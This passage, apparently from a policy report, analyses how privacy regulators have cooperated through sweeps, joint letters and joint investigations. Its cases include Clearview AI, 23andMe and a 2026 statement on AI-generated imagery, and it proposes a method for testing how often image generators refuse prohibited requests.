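After the 2015 children's privacy sweep, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada sent 29 letters and received 12 replies, according to its *So whatever happened with that Children's Privacy Sweep, you ask?* (2016). Eight of the 13 services aimed at children replied. The office reported this as a response rate of 83%, but its counts give 62%, or 73% without the two letters that came back unread. Only four of the 16 general services popular with children replied.

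Three companies reached level 3. YTV, a television channel, said it had stopped collecting children's contact details for contests and would ask for a parent's instead. It also added a prominent warning before children leave its site. Santa's Village, an amusement park, changed its website after seeing the regulator's blog post and before receiving any letter. It made clear that the section asking for names and email addresses was for adults. Bell Media added a parental consent box and an easy way to delete a profile on MuchMusic.com. It also said it had deleted the profiles of users under 13, though outsiders could not easily confirm this.

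FIFA, the world football federation, reached level 2. It planned to review its digital platforms and said it would block under-18s from its online club until it finished the review. None of these companies reached level 4, because the office did not re-check all the sites and published no later test of the changes.

The evidence that regulators caused these changes is much stronger than it is for the app stores. The companies fixed the specific faults that the Canadian office pointed out, and A&W did so shortly after the results came out. The office had no power to fine them. But the changes were cheap, and companies with a general audience mostly ignored the letters. Popular image generators also have a general audience, and an effective safeguard may drive away users.

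It is also unclear what international cooperation added to the sweep. The Canadian office chose the services, wrote the letters and published the criticism itself. The other authorities may have helped with the method and publicity, but a Canadian amusement park would probably have corrected its web page without them.

### A sweep of image generators

Photo-editing services made up only about 1% of the 2025 sample, and GPEN placed AI products in a miscellaneous category. A sweep of image generators would therefore need its own list of services and its own questions. The list should include standalone apps, image tools built into social networks and websites that advertise nudification, because each may have different safeguards. Testers should record the date, the country, the type of account and, where possible, the version of the model.

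Four things are open to lawful checks.

| Check | What testers do | What the result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Published safeguards | Read the terms, privacy policy and any public impact assessment, and see whether someone without an account can report a picture | Whether the safeguards work |
| Age checks | Record when the service asks for a user's age, what proof it wants and whether the image tools are available before that | How many children use the service |
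| Speed of removal | Ask the service to delete a test picture, and time the deletion of the picture and its copies | How it treats real victims, especially when the facts are in dispute |
| Refusals | Submit photos of consenting adults with a fixed set of prohibited and ordinary requests | How it responds to determined abusers |

A test of whether generators refuse prohibited requests should also include ordinary ones, because a generator that refuses everything would otherwise get a perfect score. Authorities should keep the exact wording of the prohibited requests confidential to stop companies from tuning their filters to it and abusers from copying it. They should also not announce the test week. Canada's regulator announced the 2025 sweep on its opening day in *OPC joins 2025 Global Privacy Enforcement Network sweep* (2025). That did little harm because the sweep checked privacy policies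 and account settings, but an AI company could tighten a filter within hours and loosen it a week later.

Testing whether a service refuses to make sexual images will sometimes produce one of the tester, so consent has to be specific. Volunteers should know which kinds of image might result, who will see them, how long the regulator will keep them and how to withdraw. They should come from outside the regulator's staff, because an employee may find it hard to say no to an employer. The company being tested also receives the volunteer's photo and may store it or use it for training, and no regulator can promise that it won't. Test accounts should keep images private, and each regulator should hold its own images and pool only the scores.

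A volunteer who agreed to the picture cannot test removal by reporting that it was made without consent, because the report would be false. The volunteer can instead withdraw consent and ask for deletion, which is a genuine request where the law gives people that right. Deletion takes longer than a half-hour visit, so regulators would have to keep timing it after the sweep week.

Some countries restrict making sexual images even with consent, and a service's terms may forbid the test. Testers should also avoid bypassing technical barriers, because that could break computer misuse laws. An authority with legal doubts about the test could do only the other three checks, just as authorities already answer only the parts of a questionnaire that suit them.

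Nobody should use this method to test for sexual images of children. Making such an image is a serious crime in most countries, and in many of them the law also covers computer-generated images. A parent cannot consent on a child's behalf, and a regulator's good intentions are not a general defence. In November 2025 the UK government proposed a narrow exemption that would let authorised bodies, including AI developers and child protection organisations, test models for this material. The exemption would not protect a sweeper in another country.

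A privacy regulator without legal permission to test a service's outputs should leave that testing to bodies that have it. The regulator can still ask the company for its own test records and check whether the service has a working channel for reporting abuse. If a sweeper comes across a suspected image of child abuse by accident, the sweeper has to stop the test and the authority has to follow its national reporting procedure.

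### What a clean result proves

If a generator refuses all 300 prohibited requests in a test, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1% at the usual 95% confidence level. If *p* is the true failure rate and the trials are independent, the chance of 300 refusals in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%. When a test finds no failures, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives a quick approximation of this upper limit.

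A hypothetical service that handles a million edits a day with a 1% failure rate would produce 10,000 harmful images daily if every edit were a request like those in the test. If only one edit in a hundred were, it would produce 100. Regulators therefore need to know how many abusive requests a service receives as well as how often it fails. Outside groups have estimated how many sexualised images Grok produced, but those estimates do not show how many requests it refused.

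Joint testing has a statistical advantage. If 27 authorities each ran 300 trials on the same generator without a failure, their 8,100 combined results would reduce the upper limit on the failure rate from 1% to about 0.04%, or some 370 images per million abusive requests. One authority could run all 8,100 trials itself, but it would have to do 27 times the work. To combine their results, the authorities would have to test the same version of the product, and companies sometimes apply different rules in different countries.

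The trials would also have to vary. Repeating one request with one photo three hundred times reveals little about other requests, because a filter that blocks the first attempt will often block the rest. The photos should show adults of different sexes, skin tones and ages, and the requests should be in several languages. A filter that works well in English may fail in Tagalog, and GPEN already has members who could test both.

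Even a varied test tends to understate what abusers can do, since they keep trying after a refusal. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of producing a harmful image, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one. A sweep that uses a fixed list of plain requests measures how well a service resists casual misuse.

Failures are more informative than clean results. A single harmful image shows that the safeguard can fail, and 15 failures in 300 trials would mean the true rate is probably between about 3% and 8%. If the company then changed its filter and a repeat test of the same size found three failures, the drop would probably not be due to chance. An unannounced repeat several months later, with new photos and wording, could provide the outside check that level 4 requires.

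## Joint letters and statements

Regulators can sign a joint letter or statement addressed to companies. Like a sweep, this requires no special powers or agreement to share files, so they can act quickly. But a company can ignore the text without breaking any law.

### How regulators write a joint text

The idea for a joint letter or statement usually comes out of a private meeting. In May 2020, according to the Global Privacy Assembly, some members of its enforcement working group met in confidence to discuss video calling, which had boomed during the Covid-19 pandemic. They shared their research and policy work, decided that the topic deserved joint action, and chose an open letter because it was quick and suitable. Six of them then drafted and signed it. A closed enforcement session also led to the 2023 statement on data scraping.

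The Global Privacy Assembly's *An Enforcement Cooperation Handbook* (2021), which the Canadian and UK regulators prepared, calls this kind of work "coordinated compliance action". It involves more cooperation than exchanging non-confidential information and much less than a joint investigation. The handbook argues that authorities have more influence when they act together, and that cooperation can help an authority withstand tight budgets and political pressure at home. This second effect benefits the regulator but does not show up in companies' conduct.

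The Global Privacy Assembly's *Resolution on Joint Statements on Emerging Global Issues* (2020) also sets out how the Assembly can issue a statement as a whole. On an urgent and uncontroversial matter, its elected Executive Committee can publish a statement within days if the committee is unanimous. On a less urgent matter, volunteers draft a text, and all members have at least seven days to comment and then 14 days to opt out or abstain. If more than 10% of members (about 15 of the more than 140) opt out or abstain, the text cannot be published in the Assembly's name, but willing members may still publish it in their own names.

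The Global Privacy Assembly's *Joint Statements* page lists only three texts, all from the Executive Committee, on the pandemic, contact tracing and the use of health data for travel. Members chose individually whether to sign the texts on video calling, scraping and AI-generated imagery. Those lists of signatories are therefore more informative than support under the opt-out procedure, which counts a member as a supporter even if it never read the draft.

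The drafters must also decide whether to write to particular companies, ask for an answer and promise a report on the answers. Some early letters had a single target. The handbook reprints one to Google about its Glass camera spectacles and another to the operators of Insecam, a website that showed footage from unsecured cameras.

### Video calling, 2020 to 2021

The privacy authorities of Australia, Canada, Gibraltar, Hong Kong, Switzerland and the UK published a joint letter on video teleconferencing on 21 July 2020, which appears in full in the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint statement on global privacy expectations of Video Teleconferencing companies* (2020). They set out five principles: security, privacy by default, attention to who was using the service, transparency, and control for the people on the call. They said providers should generally offer end-to-end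 encryption, two-factor authentication and strong passwords as standard. Callers should join with camera and microphone off, and a clear signal should tell them when a host is recording the call or tracking their attention.

The authorities sent the letter directly to Microsoft, Cisco, Zoom, Google and Houseparty, a video-chat app, and invited replies by 30 September. Five months after the letter, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Update to the joint statement on global privacy expectations* (2020) reported that all but Houseparty had replied. The authorities urged Houseparty to do so. They called the replies they had received encouraging but wanted more detail, and promised a public report in 2021.

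The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Observations following the joint statement on global privacy expectations* came out on 27 October 2021, after a series of video calls with the four companies that had replied. It describes many good practices, such as regularly trying to break into the company's own systems, turning on meeting passwords by default, and using a tool that scans social media for publicly posted meeting details and warns the host. But the authorities did not formally investigate the services, and they relied on what the companies reported and in some cases demonstrated. They also did not say which company did what, so an outsider cannot check the practices against a particular product.

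Microsoft, Cisco, Zoom and Google therefore reach level 1, a reply. They described their safeguards, but the report records no commitment from any of them to change a product. The letter is also unlikely to have caused the improvements users saw in 2020. According to Threatpost, companies had already fixed most of the security flaws reporters had found in video-calling products by the time the letter appeared.

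The companies may have influenced the regulators more than the reverse. In 2020 the authorities wanted end-to-end encryption, which prevents even the provider from listening in, to be the general standard for all data. A year later they acknowledged that it prevents phone dial-in and automatic transcription. They now recommended that companies offer it to all users, paying or not, and switch it on by default only for sensitive one-to-one calls, such as medical consultations. The regulators may have sensibly corrected their position after learning more about the technology, but this is also the kind of softening Verdier would predict when regulators cannot compel companies to act. The recommendation suggests that some users still lacked the option 15 months after the letter.

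Houseparty is the most useful case. It never contacted the six authorities as a group, even after they publicly named it, so it scores 0 for the joint letter. But when the UK regulator made separate enquiries, Houseparty gave detailed answers, and the regulator recommended steps to improve its compliance with the GDPR. The UK regulator had also signed the joint letter, but on its own it could demand information and impose fines. One case is weak evidence, but it suggests that a company pays more attention to one regulator with legal powers than to a joint letter from six. Houseparty announced in September 2021 that it would close its video service for business reasons, so nobody could observe whether it followed the recommendations.

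The US Federal Trade Commission co-chaired the working group in 2020 but did not sign the letter, and it also acted alone. That November it announced a settlement with Zoom, which it had accused of misleading users about its encryption. The settlement required Zoom to set up a security programme, and a regulator could enforce this requirement, unlike the authorities' 2021 recommendations.

### Data scraping, 2023 to 2024

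Data scraping is the automated copying of information from websites. It can contribute to likeness harms because scraped photos can end up in a face-search service, such as Clearview AI's, or in an image generator's training data.

Twelve authorities published a statement on scraping on 24 August 2023. They came from Argentina, Australia, Canada, Colombia, Hong Kong, Jersey, Mexico, Morocco, New Zealand, Norway, Switzerland and the UK, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Global Regulators Highlight Potential Harms of Data Scraping and Best Practices* (2023). Guernsey, Israel, Monaco and Spain joined later. The law firm noted that neither the Federal Trade Commission nor California's privacy agency had signed, although both belong to the Assembly. It suggested this was because of the First Amendment's protection of speech, which has led American states to exclude much publicly available information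 from their privacy laws.

The authorities' main point was that a post keeps its legal protection even when anyone can see it. Social media companies must therefore guard their users' public data against unlawful scraping, and may have to report a mass scraping incident as a data breach. The authorities wanted companies to combine defences, such as limiting how many profiles one account can visit in an hour or a day and monitoring for new accounts that start searching for other users unusually fast.

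*Joint statement on data scraping and data protection* (2023), an announcement by the UK regulator, the ICO, invited social media companies to show how they protected people. Companies had one month to respond, according to *UK ICO publishes joint statement on data scraping*, a summary by the law firm RPC. The authorities sent copies to the owners of YouTube, TikTok, Facebook and Instagram, LinkedIn, Weibo and X.

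The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Concluding joint statement on data scraping and the protection of privacy* (2024) describes the responses the authorities received. All 16 endorsed it, 14 months after the first text. They had exchanged letters and met online with "several" of the six companies. An industry alliance against unauthorised scraping and a commercial scraping company had also approached them. The social media companies generally confirmed that they already used many of the recommended defences. They also described others, such as random account addresses and page layouts that make automated copying harder, and said that both they and the scrapers were now using AI.

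These replies rate level 1 at most, and no particular company can receive that score because the signatories did not disclose which of the six had answered. A reader cannot tell whether X or TikTok took part, for example. Confidentiality may have made the companies more candid, but it also meant giving up the kind of mild public pressure the authorities had put on Houseparty.

The companies had their own reason to agree with the regulators, because scraping also harms their business. They may want to sell access to their users' posts or train their own AI models on them, and scrapers take the same material without paying. In July 2023, a month before the twelve regulators issued their statement, X limited how many posts its users could read per day, and its owner, Elon Musk, blamed scraping.

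The subjects on which users' and companies' interests diverge are more revealing. The companies said that they let some partners collect data in bulk under contract, and that it was hard to know whether those partners kept to the permitted uses. The authorities answered that a clause telling partners to obey the law was not enough, and that companies had to monitor compliance and enforce their terms, a stricter standard than a company would have chosen for itself. The authorities also asked the companies about using scraped data, or their own users' posts, to train AI models, but published only a reminder that privacy law applies. They did not report what any company had told them about its training data, which is probably what users would most like to know.

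The Global Privacy Assembly counts the scraping work among its "high-impact enforcement initiatives". The work produced clearer guidance, which smaller websites can also use. But neither statement identifies any practice that a named company changed. The signatories ended by thanking the companies for making formal enforcement unnecessary, though it is hard to see how they could know this without testing the companies' defences.

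### What the 2026 statement asks for

The statement on AI-generated imagery is much shorter than the texts on video calling and scraping, with less than two pages of text followed by seven pages of signatures. The signatories address every organisation that develops or uses AI systems to generate content, and set out four principles.

Organisations should adopt robust safeguards against the misuse of personal information and the generation of intimate or otherwise harmful images, particularly of children. They should be open about what their systems can do, what uses they allow and what happens to users who break the rules. They should give people an effective way to request the removal of harmful content and respond quickly to those requests. They should also address risks to children with stronger safeguards and with information that children, parents and teachers can understand.

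Few companies would object to these expectations, and it would usually be hard to get everyone to agree that a company had failed to meet them. The signatories do not say how often a safeguard may fail before it stops being robust, or how many hours count as rapid removal. By contrast, the US Take It Down Act of 2025 gives platforms 48 hours to remove an intimate image after a valid request from the person depicted, and the Federal Trade Commission enforces it.

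The signatories also did not say who is responsible when one company develops the model, another builds it into an app and a third hosts the pictures. Each company might reasonably think that another has the duty to remove an image.

In their joint statement, 61 privacy authorities reminded organisations that their systems must comply with the law, including privacy rules, and noted that creating non-consensual intimate imagery can be a crime in many jurisdictions. They did not commit themselves to the view that generating such an image breaches privacy law, although *Privacy Regulators in 61 Countries Back Enforcement Against AI Deepfakes* (Jahangir, 2026) reported that they had declared the imagery a privacy violation. Laws differ among the authorities, and some of them were investigating Grok at the time and had good reason not to prejudge the outcome.

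The authorities named no company, set no deadline and asked for no reply. They called on organisations to "engage proactively with regulators", but made no specific request that a company could be said to have ignored. They promised only to share information with one another.

### Who signed and who did not

The 61 signatories are authorities from fewer than 61 countries. They are 41 national authorities, two EU bodies, six authorities from territories such as Jersey and Hong Kong, and twelve from provinces, states and other parts of countries. Five of the 61 are Canadian. Fewer than half of the Assembly signed, based on the Future of Privacy Forum's count of over 140 members.

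Ireland's privacy regulator is probably the signatory that image companies have most reason to listen to. It leads GDPR cases against the many technology companies with their main European base there, and had already opened an investigation into Grok, as Gabriela Zanfir-Fortuna of the Future of Privacy Forum told Jahangir. Regulators in the UK, South Korea and Brazil also signed, and all three can stop a company from processing data.

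Only 13 of the EU's 27 national authorities signed individually. Spain's did not, though the Basque and Catalan authorities did. The chair of the European Data Protection Board, which includes all 27, also signed on the Board's behalf, so the missing signatures matter less.

The absence of the United States is more serious because xAI, OpenAI, Google and Meta are based there. No American authority signed the 2014 app store letter, the video-calling letter or either scraping statement. Zanfir-Fortuna blamed the lack of a federal privacy law. That explains why the country has no dedicated privacy regulator, but the Federal Trade Commission is an accredited member of the Assembly and has co-chaired the group that coordinated the statement. It could have signed as an enforcer of consumer protection law, so the decision not to sign was probably also political or legal.

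Japan's regulator co-sponsored the 2020 resolution that encouraged members to support joint statements, but it did not sign this one or the texts on video calling and scraping. Hong Kong's regulator is the only signatory from China, another major developer of image models. Verdier's theory predicts that regulators in companies' home countries will stay away, which fits the absence of the United States and mainland China. It fits less well elsewhere, because the British and German regulators signed although both countries have developers of image models.

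Regulators from 13 of the 16 countries and territories behind the 2024 scraping statement also signed the new one. The exceptions are the regulators of Spain and Morocco and Australia's federal regulator. All three signed in 2024, so they clearly do not object to joint statements in general. Australia also has a separate online safety regulator that handles intimate image abuse, and its privacy regulator may have preferred to leave the subject to that body. This is a guess, and a regulator may also not sign because an official was too busy.

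### What followed

The co-chairs of the working group gave Jahangir examples of cooperation from the weeks around the statement. Hong Kong's regulator had published advice for the public on using AI chatbots safely, which helped to inspire a joint advisory on AI-generated imagery by the commissioners of Guernsey, Jersey and the Isle of Man. This borrowing between authorities fits the pattern Slaughter describes. But the Hong Kong advice was aimed at users, and victims are usually harmed by someone else's use of the tool.

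The co-chairs accepted that the law can limit what authorities share, particularly personal data, but said authorities could discuss the vast majority of compliance work to some extent. Outsiders cannot see whether such discussions took place after February or what they achieved.

The subject soon became less prominent in public. Dufresne's update in the Global Privacy Assembly's *GPA Newsletter* (2026), four months after the statement, covered new subcommittees, a web page for members and arrangements for the November conference, but did not mention AI-generated imagery. Deepfakes came up at the conference, but no reported resolution dealt with them. Guernsey's regulator led one panel on protecting children from online harm and another on how regulators can be effective in the age of AI, according to Guernsey Press.

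The Assembly does not appear to have published a report on how companies responded to the statement. It may be too early, since the reports on video calling and scraping took 15 and 14 months, and a similar pace would mean the spring of 2027. But the earlier signatories had replies to report on, whereas the authorities that signed in 2026 did not ask for any and would have to request them first.

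For the same reason, the statement has no score on the scale of change. Level 0 requires a dated request that a company ignored. It would also be hard to credit the statement with any changes an image company made after 23 February. According to Jahangir, investigations into AI-generated sexualised imagery were under way in at least eight countries when the statement came out. An open investigation gives a company a much stronger reason to act than a joint statement does.

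| | Video calling | Data scraping | AI-generated imagery |
|---|---|---|---|
| First text | July 2020 | August 2023 | February 2026 |
| Signatories | 6 | 12, later 16 | 61 |
| Companies that received it directly | 5, named | 6, named | None named |
| Reply requested | By 30 September 2020 | By 24 September 2023 | No |
| A typical demand | Two-factor authentication as standard | Limits on how many profiles an account can visit | "Robust safeguards" |
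| Who answered | Microsoft, Cisco, Zoom and Google, but not Houseparty | "Several" companies, not identified | No reply requested |
| Follow-up report | October 2021 | October 2024 | None promised |
| Level on the scale | 1 for those that answered, 0 for Houseparty | 1 for those that answered | Cannot be scored |

In the table, the texts with more signatories make vaguer demands. Three texts on different subjects are too few to establish a rule, and image generators are harder to regulate with a checklist than video calls are. Still, this pattern is what one would expect if each additional signatory has to accept every sentence.

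### The argument over broad, mild texts

The best reason to write a broad text is that many signatories have little capacity to act alone. An office in Cabo Verde or Ecuador that wants to question an AI company can now cite a position it shares with the French, British and Korean regulators. The Assembly wrote in 2020 that members could refer to joint statements in their national work. If these offices do so, the effect will appear in the cases they open over the next few years.

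A public warning would also make it hard for a developer that released an image tool without safeguards after February 2026 to argue that nobody had foreseen the harm. This matters under the GDPR because the size of a fine depends partly on whether the breach was deliberate or negligent. Owen Bennett, a specialist in platform regulation, told Jahangir that the statement is a warning to companies that regulators will share intelligence about those that do not cooperate. The statement also came out quickly for one involving 61 public bodies, about two months after the wave of sexualised images on X. A stricter text would have taken longer to negotiate.

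Critics can reply that a standard no company can fail does not require companies to do anything. A developer could announce that it supports all four principles and gain a reputation for responsibility without improving its model's safeguards. Regulators may also treat a successful statement as a substitute for enforcement, as the thanks at the end of the scraping text suggest. A large number of signatures does not make up for a missing signature from the authority in a company's home country. Zanfir-Fortuna, who is otherwise positive about the statement, thinks that when a company resists, enforcement is virtually impossible without that authority's support.

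The critics are right so far about the effect on companies, since no letter or statement since 2020 has been documented as changing a named product. The supporters are probably right that the statement was still worth publishing, because it took few resources and may help smaller authorities. Their argument is strongest if regulators follow the statement with further action.

Regulators can combine broad support with specific demands by having different groups sign different documents. A few of the 61 could write to the companies behind the most popular image generators and ask what share of prohibited requests their filters stop and how long they take to remove a reported picture. They could set a deadline and publish the names of companies that do not answer. Six authorities took about two months to go from a private meeting to the video-calling letter. The Houseparty case suggests that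 the group should include at least one authority that can compel a reply.

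## Joint investigations

Houseparty could ignore a letter from six authorities because they sent it without using their legal powers. In a joint investigation, regulators use those powers to demand documents and, in some countries, to issue orders or fines. Joint investigations have led to the clearest changes in companies' conduct so far, but they have also met the most stubborn refusal, from the facial recognition company Clearview AI.

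### How regulators run a case together

The partners first need a lawful way to share evidence. For their case against the genetic testing company 23andMe, the Canadian and UK offices relied on a memorandum of understanding, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint investigation into a data breach at 23andMe* (2025). Canada and Australia used the APEC arrangement to investigate the dating site Ashley Madison, according to *Joint investigation of Ashley Madison* (2016) by the OAIC, Australia's privacy regulator. In the year to March 2026, Canada made new agreements with the UK, France and Japan, and updated a memorandum with Ontario that allows joint investigations, according to the Canadian office's *Championing privacy in the age of AI* (2026).

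Each regulator then opens its own case under its own law. The Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta's *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) has four file numbers on its cover, one for each office that took part. Because the cases are separate, a company's win in one regulator's courts does not end the others. But the company can also contest the same facts several times, as Clearview has done.

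The partners agree on a limited set of questions. In the 23andMe case, they asked what a hacker had obtained, whether the company's security was adequate, and whether it had properly warned customers and regulators. They then share the work of questioning the company. In the Ashley Madison investigation, the team interviewed four executives, had staff walk them through the website and studied the company's security manuals. The Canadian office's technologists compared this material with the files the hackers had posted online.

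Once they have the evidence, the regulators send the company a preliminary report and consider its reply. 23andMe replied in writing, and the UK regulator also held an oral hearing in its own proceedings. The final report usually gives one account of the facts and a separate legal conclusion for each regulator. Canada's regulator called its 23andMe case "well-founded and resolved", meaning that the company had broken the law and since fixed the problem. The UK regulator fined the company on the same facts. Canada has another label, "conditionally resolved", for a company that has promised to fix a problem but has not finished.

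The last step is to check that the company keeps its promises. Regulators may sign a binding agreement with it or require regular progress reports. A case that the Canadian office handled alone shows why these checks matter. In 2011 the retailer Staples promised to improve how it wiped returned laptops. When the office investigated again, it found that Staples had resold laptops with previous owners' data still on them, and that some of the old problems had lasted 15 years.

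### Ashley Madison, 2015 to 2016

Ashley Madison was a dating site for people seeking affairs, run by Avid Life Media of Toronto. In July 2015 hackers threatened to publish its users' details unless the company closed it. Avid Life refused, and in August the hackers posted data from about 36 million accounts. Blackmailers then wrote to some users, threatening to tell their families or employers.

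Canada and Australia opened their cases on 21 August 2015 and, with Avid Life's full cooperation, published their report a year later. The company had no office in Australia, so the Australian regulator had to show that Avid Life did business there. It pointed to the company's Australian advertising, its web pages for Australian users and the data it collected from people there.

The regulators found that Avid Life had no adequate overall security plan. It also kept the profiles of people who had left, charged users to delete a profile completely, and did not check that email addresses belonged to the people who signed up with them. The company accepted every recommendation and signed a compliance agreement with the Canadian office and an undertaking with the Australian one, both enforceable in court.

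Neither regulator fined the company. BetaKit's *Joint investigation with Canadian privacy commissioner finds Ashley Madison violated privacy laws* noted that the US Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company at the same time. In December 2016 Avid Life's successor agreed to pay $1.6 million to settle with the Commission and a group of American states.

Avid Life reached level 3 on the scale of change. It hired a new head of security and brought in the consultancy Deloitte in October 2015, ten months before the regulators published their recommendations. The investigation had already begun by then, but the hack alone gave the company an urgent reason to act. The regulators' main contribution was probably to turn repairs made in a crisis into obligations with deadlines. The company also had to give them an independent report on its progress in 2017, which an outsider would need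 to see to award level 4.

### Clearview AI in Canada

Clearview AI, a New York company, sells a search engine for faces. Its software scans the public internet, copies pictures of faces along with details such as the page's address, and turns each face into numbers that represent its features. A police officer can upload a photo of a stranger and get back matching pictures with links to where they appeared, which often reveal the person's name. The people in the database did not agree to this, and most do not know they are in it.

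In February 2020, a month after *The New York Times* brought Clearview AI to public attention, the privacy commissioners of Canada, Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta began a joint investigation. They reported a year later that Clearview had collected images of Canadians' faces without consent and for a purpose that no reasonable person would consider appropriate. Clearview argued that the images were publicly available and therefore exempt from privacy law. According to the law firm Gowling WLG, the commissioners read the exemption narrowly and held that it does not necessarily cover everything people post online.

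During the investigation Clearview left the Canadian market, where its paying customer had been the national police force, the RCMP, according to Energeticcity.ca's *Clearview AI loses B.C. appeal of findings over facial recognition privacy breaches* (2026). But it refused to remove Canadians from its database. The federal commissioner could only recommend deletion, but in December 2021 the three provinces ordered Clearview to stop offering its service there, stop collecting residents' faces and delete the ones it had.

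Clearview challenged all three orders in court. In British Columbia, it argued that the province had no jurisdiction over an American company copying pictures from the internet, that an order against a company that had already left served no purpose, and that the deletion terms were vague and "impossible" to carry out, according to Torys (2025), another law firm.

The province's Supreme Court rejected these arguments in December 2024, and its Court of Appeal did the same on 18 February 2026. The appeal judges held that provincial law can apply to a foreign company that gathers residents' information. A company also cannot end a regulator's authority by leaving, according to Osler, which advises companies on privacy law. The judges accepted the order to use "best efforts" to delete the pictures, because such wording is common in privacy cases and gives a company some flexibility.

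Developers of image generators could make a claim of impossibility like Clearview's about their own training data. A photo rarely shows where the person in it lives. Even a complete deletion would not last, because the software would find the same faces again, and Clearview could only recognise and exclude them by keeping a record of each face. But when Clearview was sued in Illinois in 2020, it had already told the court that it was excluding pictures whose location data or web address pointed to that state. Such a filter would miss many people, but a "best efforts" requirement does not demand perfection.

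The joint finding has fared differently in other provinces' courts. An Alberta judge agreed in 2025 that the province's law applied to Clearview, but found that the law's consent rule restricted free expression too much because it would also cover ordinary uses of public web pages, such as search engines. The Ontario Bar Association reports that in March 2025 the Quebec court partly granted Clearview's request to keep some material confidential. In April 2026, more than six years after the investigation began, Clearview was still contesting whether it had to delete anything and asked the Supreme Court of Canada to hear its appeal from British Columbia. The parties had filed their arguments by the start of June, according to the docket in the Supreme Court of Canada's *Clearview AI Inc. v. Information and Privacy Commissioner for British Columbia* (2026).

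### Clearview AI in the UK and Australia

The UK and Australian regulators announced a joint investigation of Clearview in July 2020. They gathered evidence together and reached separate decisions. Australia's commissioner found in October 2021 that Clearview had collected sensitive information without consent and by unfair means, and told it to stop collecting the information and to destroy Australians' pictures within 90 days. Clearview appealed to a tribunal and then withdrew, so the decision stands. In August 2024 a new commissioner, Carly Kind, said that further action against the company was not warranted, and noted that regulators in several other countries had also pursued it. She did not report that Clearview had deleted the pictures.

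The UK regulator first proposed fining Clearview just over £17 million, then set the fine at £7.5 million in May 2022. It also ordered the company to stop collecting UK residents' data and delete what it held. Clearview appealed, arguing that the regulator had no authority over it. The company has no presence in the UK and no British police forces as clients, according to the law firm DAC Beachcroft.

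The UK GDPR applies to a company abroad if its use of data relates to monitoring the behaviour of people in the UK. It does not apply to activities that lay outside the scope of EU law when the UK was a member, such as the work of foreign governments. In October 2023 the First-tier Tribunal, which hears appeals against the regulator, found that Clearview's work was related to such monitoring but fell outside the law's scope because its clients were foreign state agencies. It therefore ruled that the regulator had no power to issue the fine or the order.

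The Upper Tribunal reversed this in October 2025. It agreed with the regulator on three of four grounds and held that serving foreign police forces did not put a private company beyond the reach of UK law, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). It sent the case back to the First-tier Tribunal to decide whether Clearview had broken the law. In December it allowed Clearview to appeal before the First-tier Tribunal decides.

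The Court of Appeal heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026. According to Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, the court must decide whether Clearview itself monitors people, whether its work relates to monitoring by its clients, and whether it escapes the law because those clients are foreign states. The appeal fails if Clearview itself does the monitoring. If only its clients do, the outcome depends on whether working for foreign states exempts it. The charity Privacy International, which supports the regulator in court, argues that only a government can claim a government's immunity, and that Clearview doesn't claim it for its own activities. That seems the better argument, because otherwise any contractor could avoid privacy law by working only for foreign states.

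Burt (2026) reports in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* that Clearview has told the court a deletion order could put it out of business. No judgment had appeared by early December. Even if the regulator wins, the First-tier Tribunal still has to hear the main case, and Clearview does not have to pay the fine until the appeals are over.

### What Clearview paid, and what it left

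European authorities that acted alone have done no better. Because Clearview has no base in the EU, it has no lead authority under the GDPR, and any national regulator can bring a case. Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022. France added €5.2 million the next year because the company had not shown that it was complying, and the Netherlands imposed €30.5 million in 2024. These fines total almost €96 million, and there is no public sign that Clearview has paid any of them. American courts generally won't collect another government's fines, so a regulator needs assets in its own country that it can seize.

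In *60 miliard tváří* ("60 billion faces"), a 2026 Czech report, Vlačihová calls the Clearview case a test of the GDPR's enforcement tools that is going badly. Some campaigners are now pursuing individuals. In October 2025 noyb, an Austrian privacy group, filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers, which could affect the managers if they travel to Europe.

Clearview left Canada, which counts as a visible change (level 3) in where it sells its service. It probably lost little by leaving, since most of its business was with American police. Its British and Australian business had consisted mainly of police trials, which ended before the regulators reached their decisions. On the collection of faces it reached only level 1, because it replied to the regulators but refused to comply. The regulators did not slow the collection. Clearview's database held about three billion pictures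 when the Canadian commissioners investigated, and by 2025 the company was advertising more than 60 billion.

The most effective limits on Clearview came from the United States. In 2022 Clearview settled a lawsuit brought by the American Civil Liberties Union under an Illinois biometric data law that lets individuals sue. The company agreed to stop selling access to its database to most private companies nationwide and, for five years, to any buyer in Illinois, including the police. In a separate class action, lawyers negotiated a share in the company's value for the people in the database, but a federal appeals court threw out the deal and called its benefits "meager", according to Law360's *7th Circ. Nixes Clearview AI Privacy Deal Over Class Rift*.

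### 23andMe, 2024 to 2025

Between April and September 2023, a hacker broke into 23andMe accounts by trying passwords stolen from other websites. The hacker opened only 18,222 accounts, but a feature that matched users with genetic relatives exposed information about almost 7 million people. The Canadian and UK regulators announced a joint investigation in June 2024 and published their findings a year later.

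The investigators found basic security failures at 23andMe. The company accepted eight-character passwords and did not require a second proof of identity at login, partly to spare customers inconvenience. In July 2023 the hacker logged in to one account more than a million times in a day and crashed the platform, but the company still did not detect the attack.

Working together also helped the regulators notice that 23andMe had given them different accounts of its data breach. In December 2023 the company told the Canadian office that the hacker had taken some customers' raw DNA data. It did not tell the UK office until 24 June 2024, after the two offices had asked about it, and said the omission was unintentional.

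The UK regulator fined 23andMe £2.31 million, about half of what it first proposed and roughly £15 for each affected British customer. Canada's regulator could not impose a penalty, although about twice as many customers were affected there. CP24 (2025), a Canadian broadcaster, reported this difference when the two commissioners announced their findings together in Ottawa.

23andMe reached level 3 because any customer could see that the second login step had become compulsory. But the company made this change about a month after discovering the breach in October 2023, long before the joint investigation. The regulators wrote that many later improvements matched concerns they had raised. This is some evidence of influence, but the company also faced class actions and had good reason to reassure its customers.

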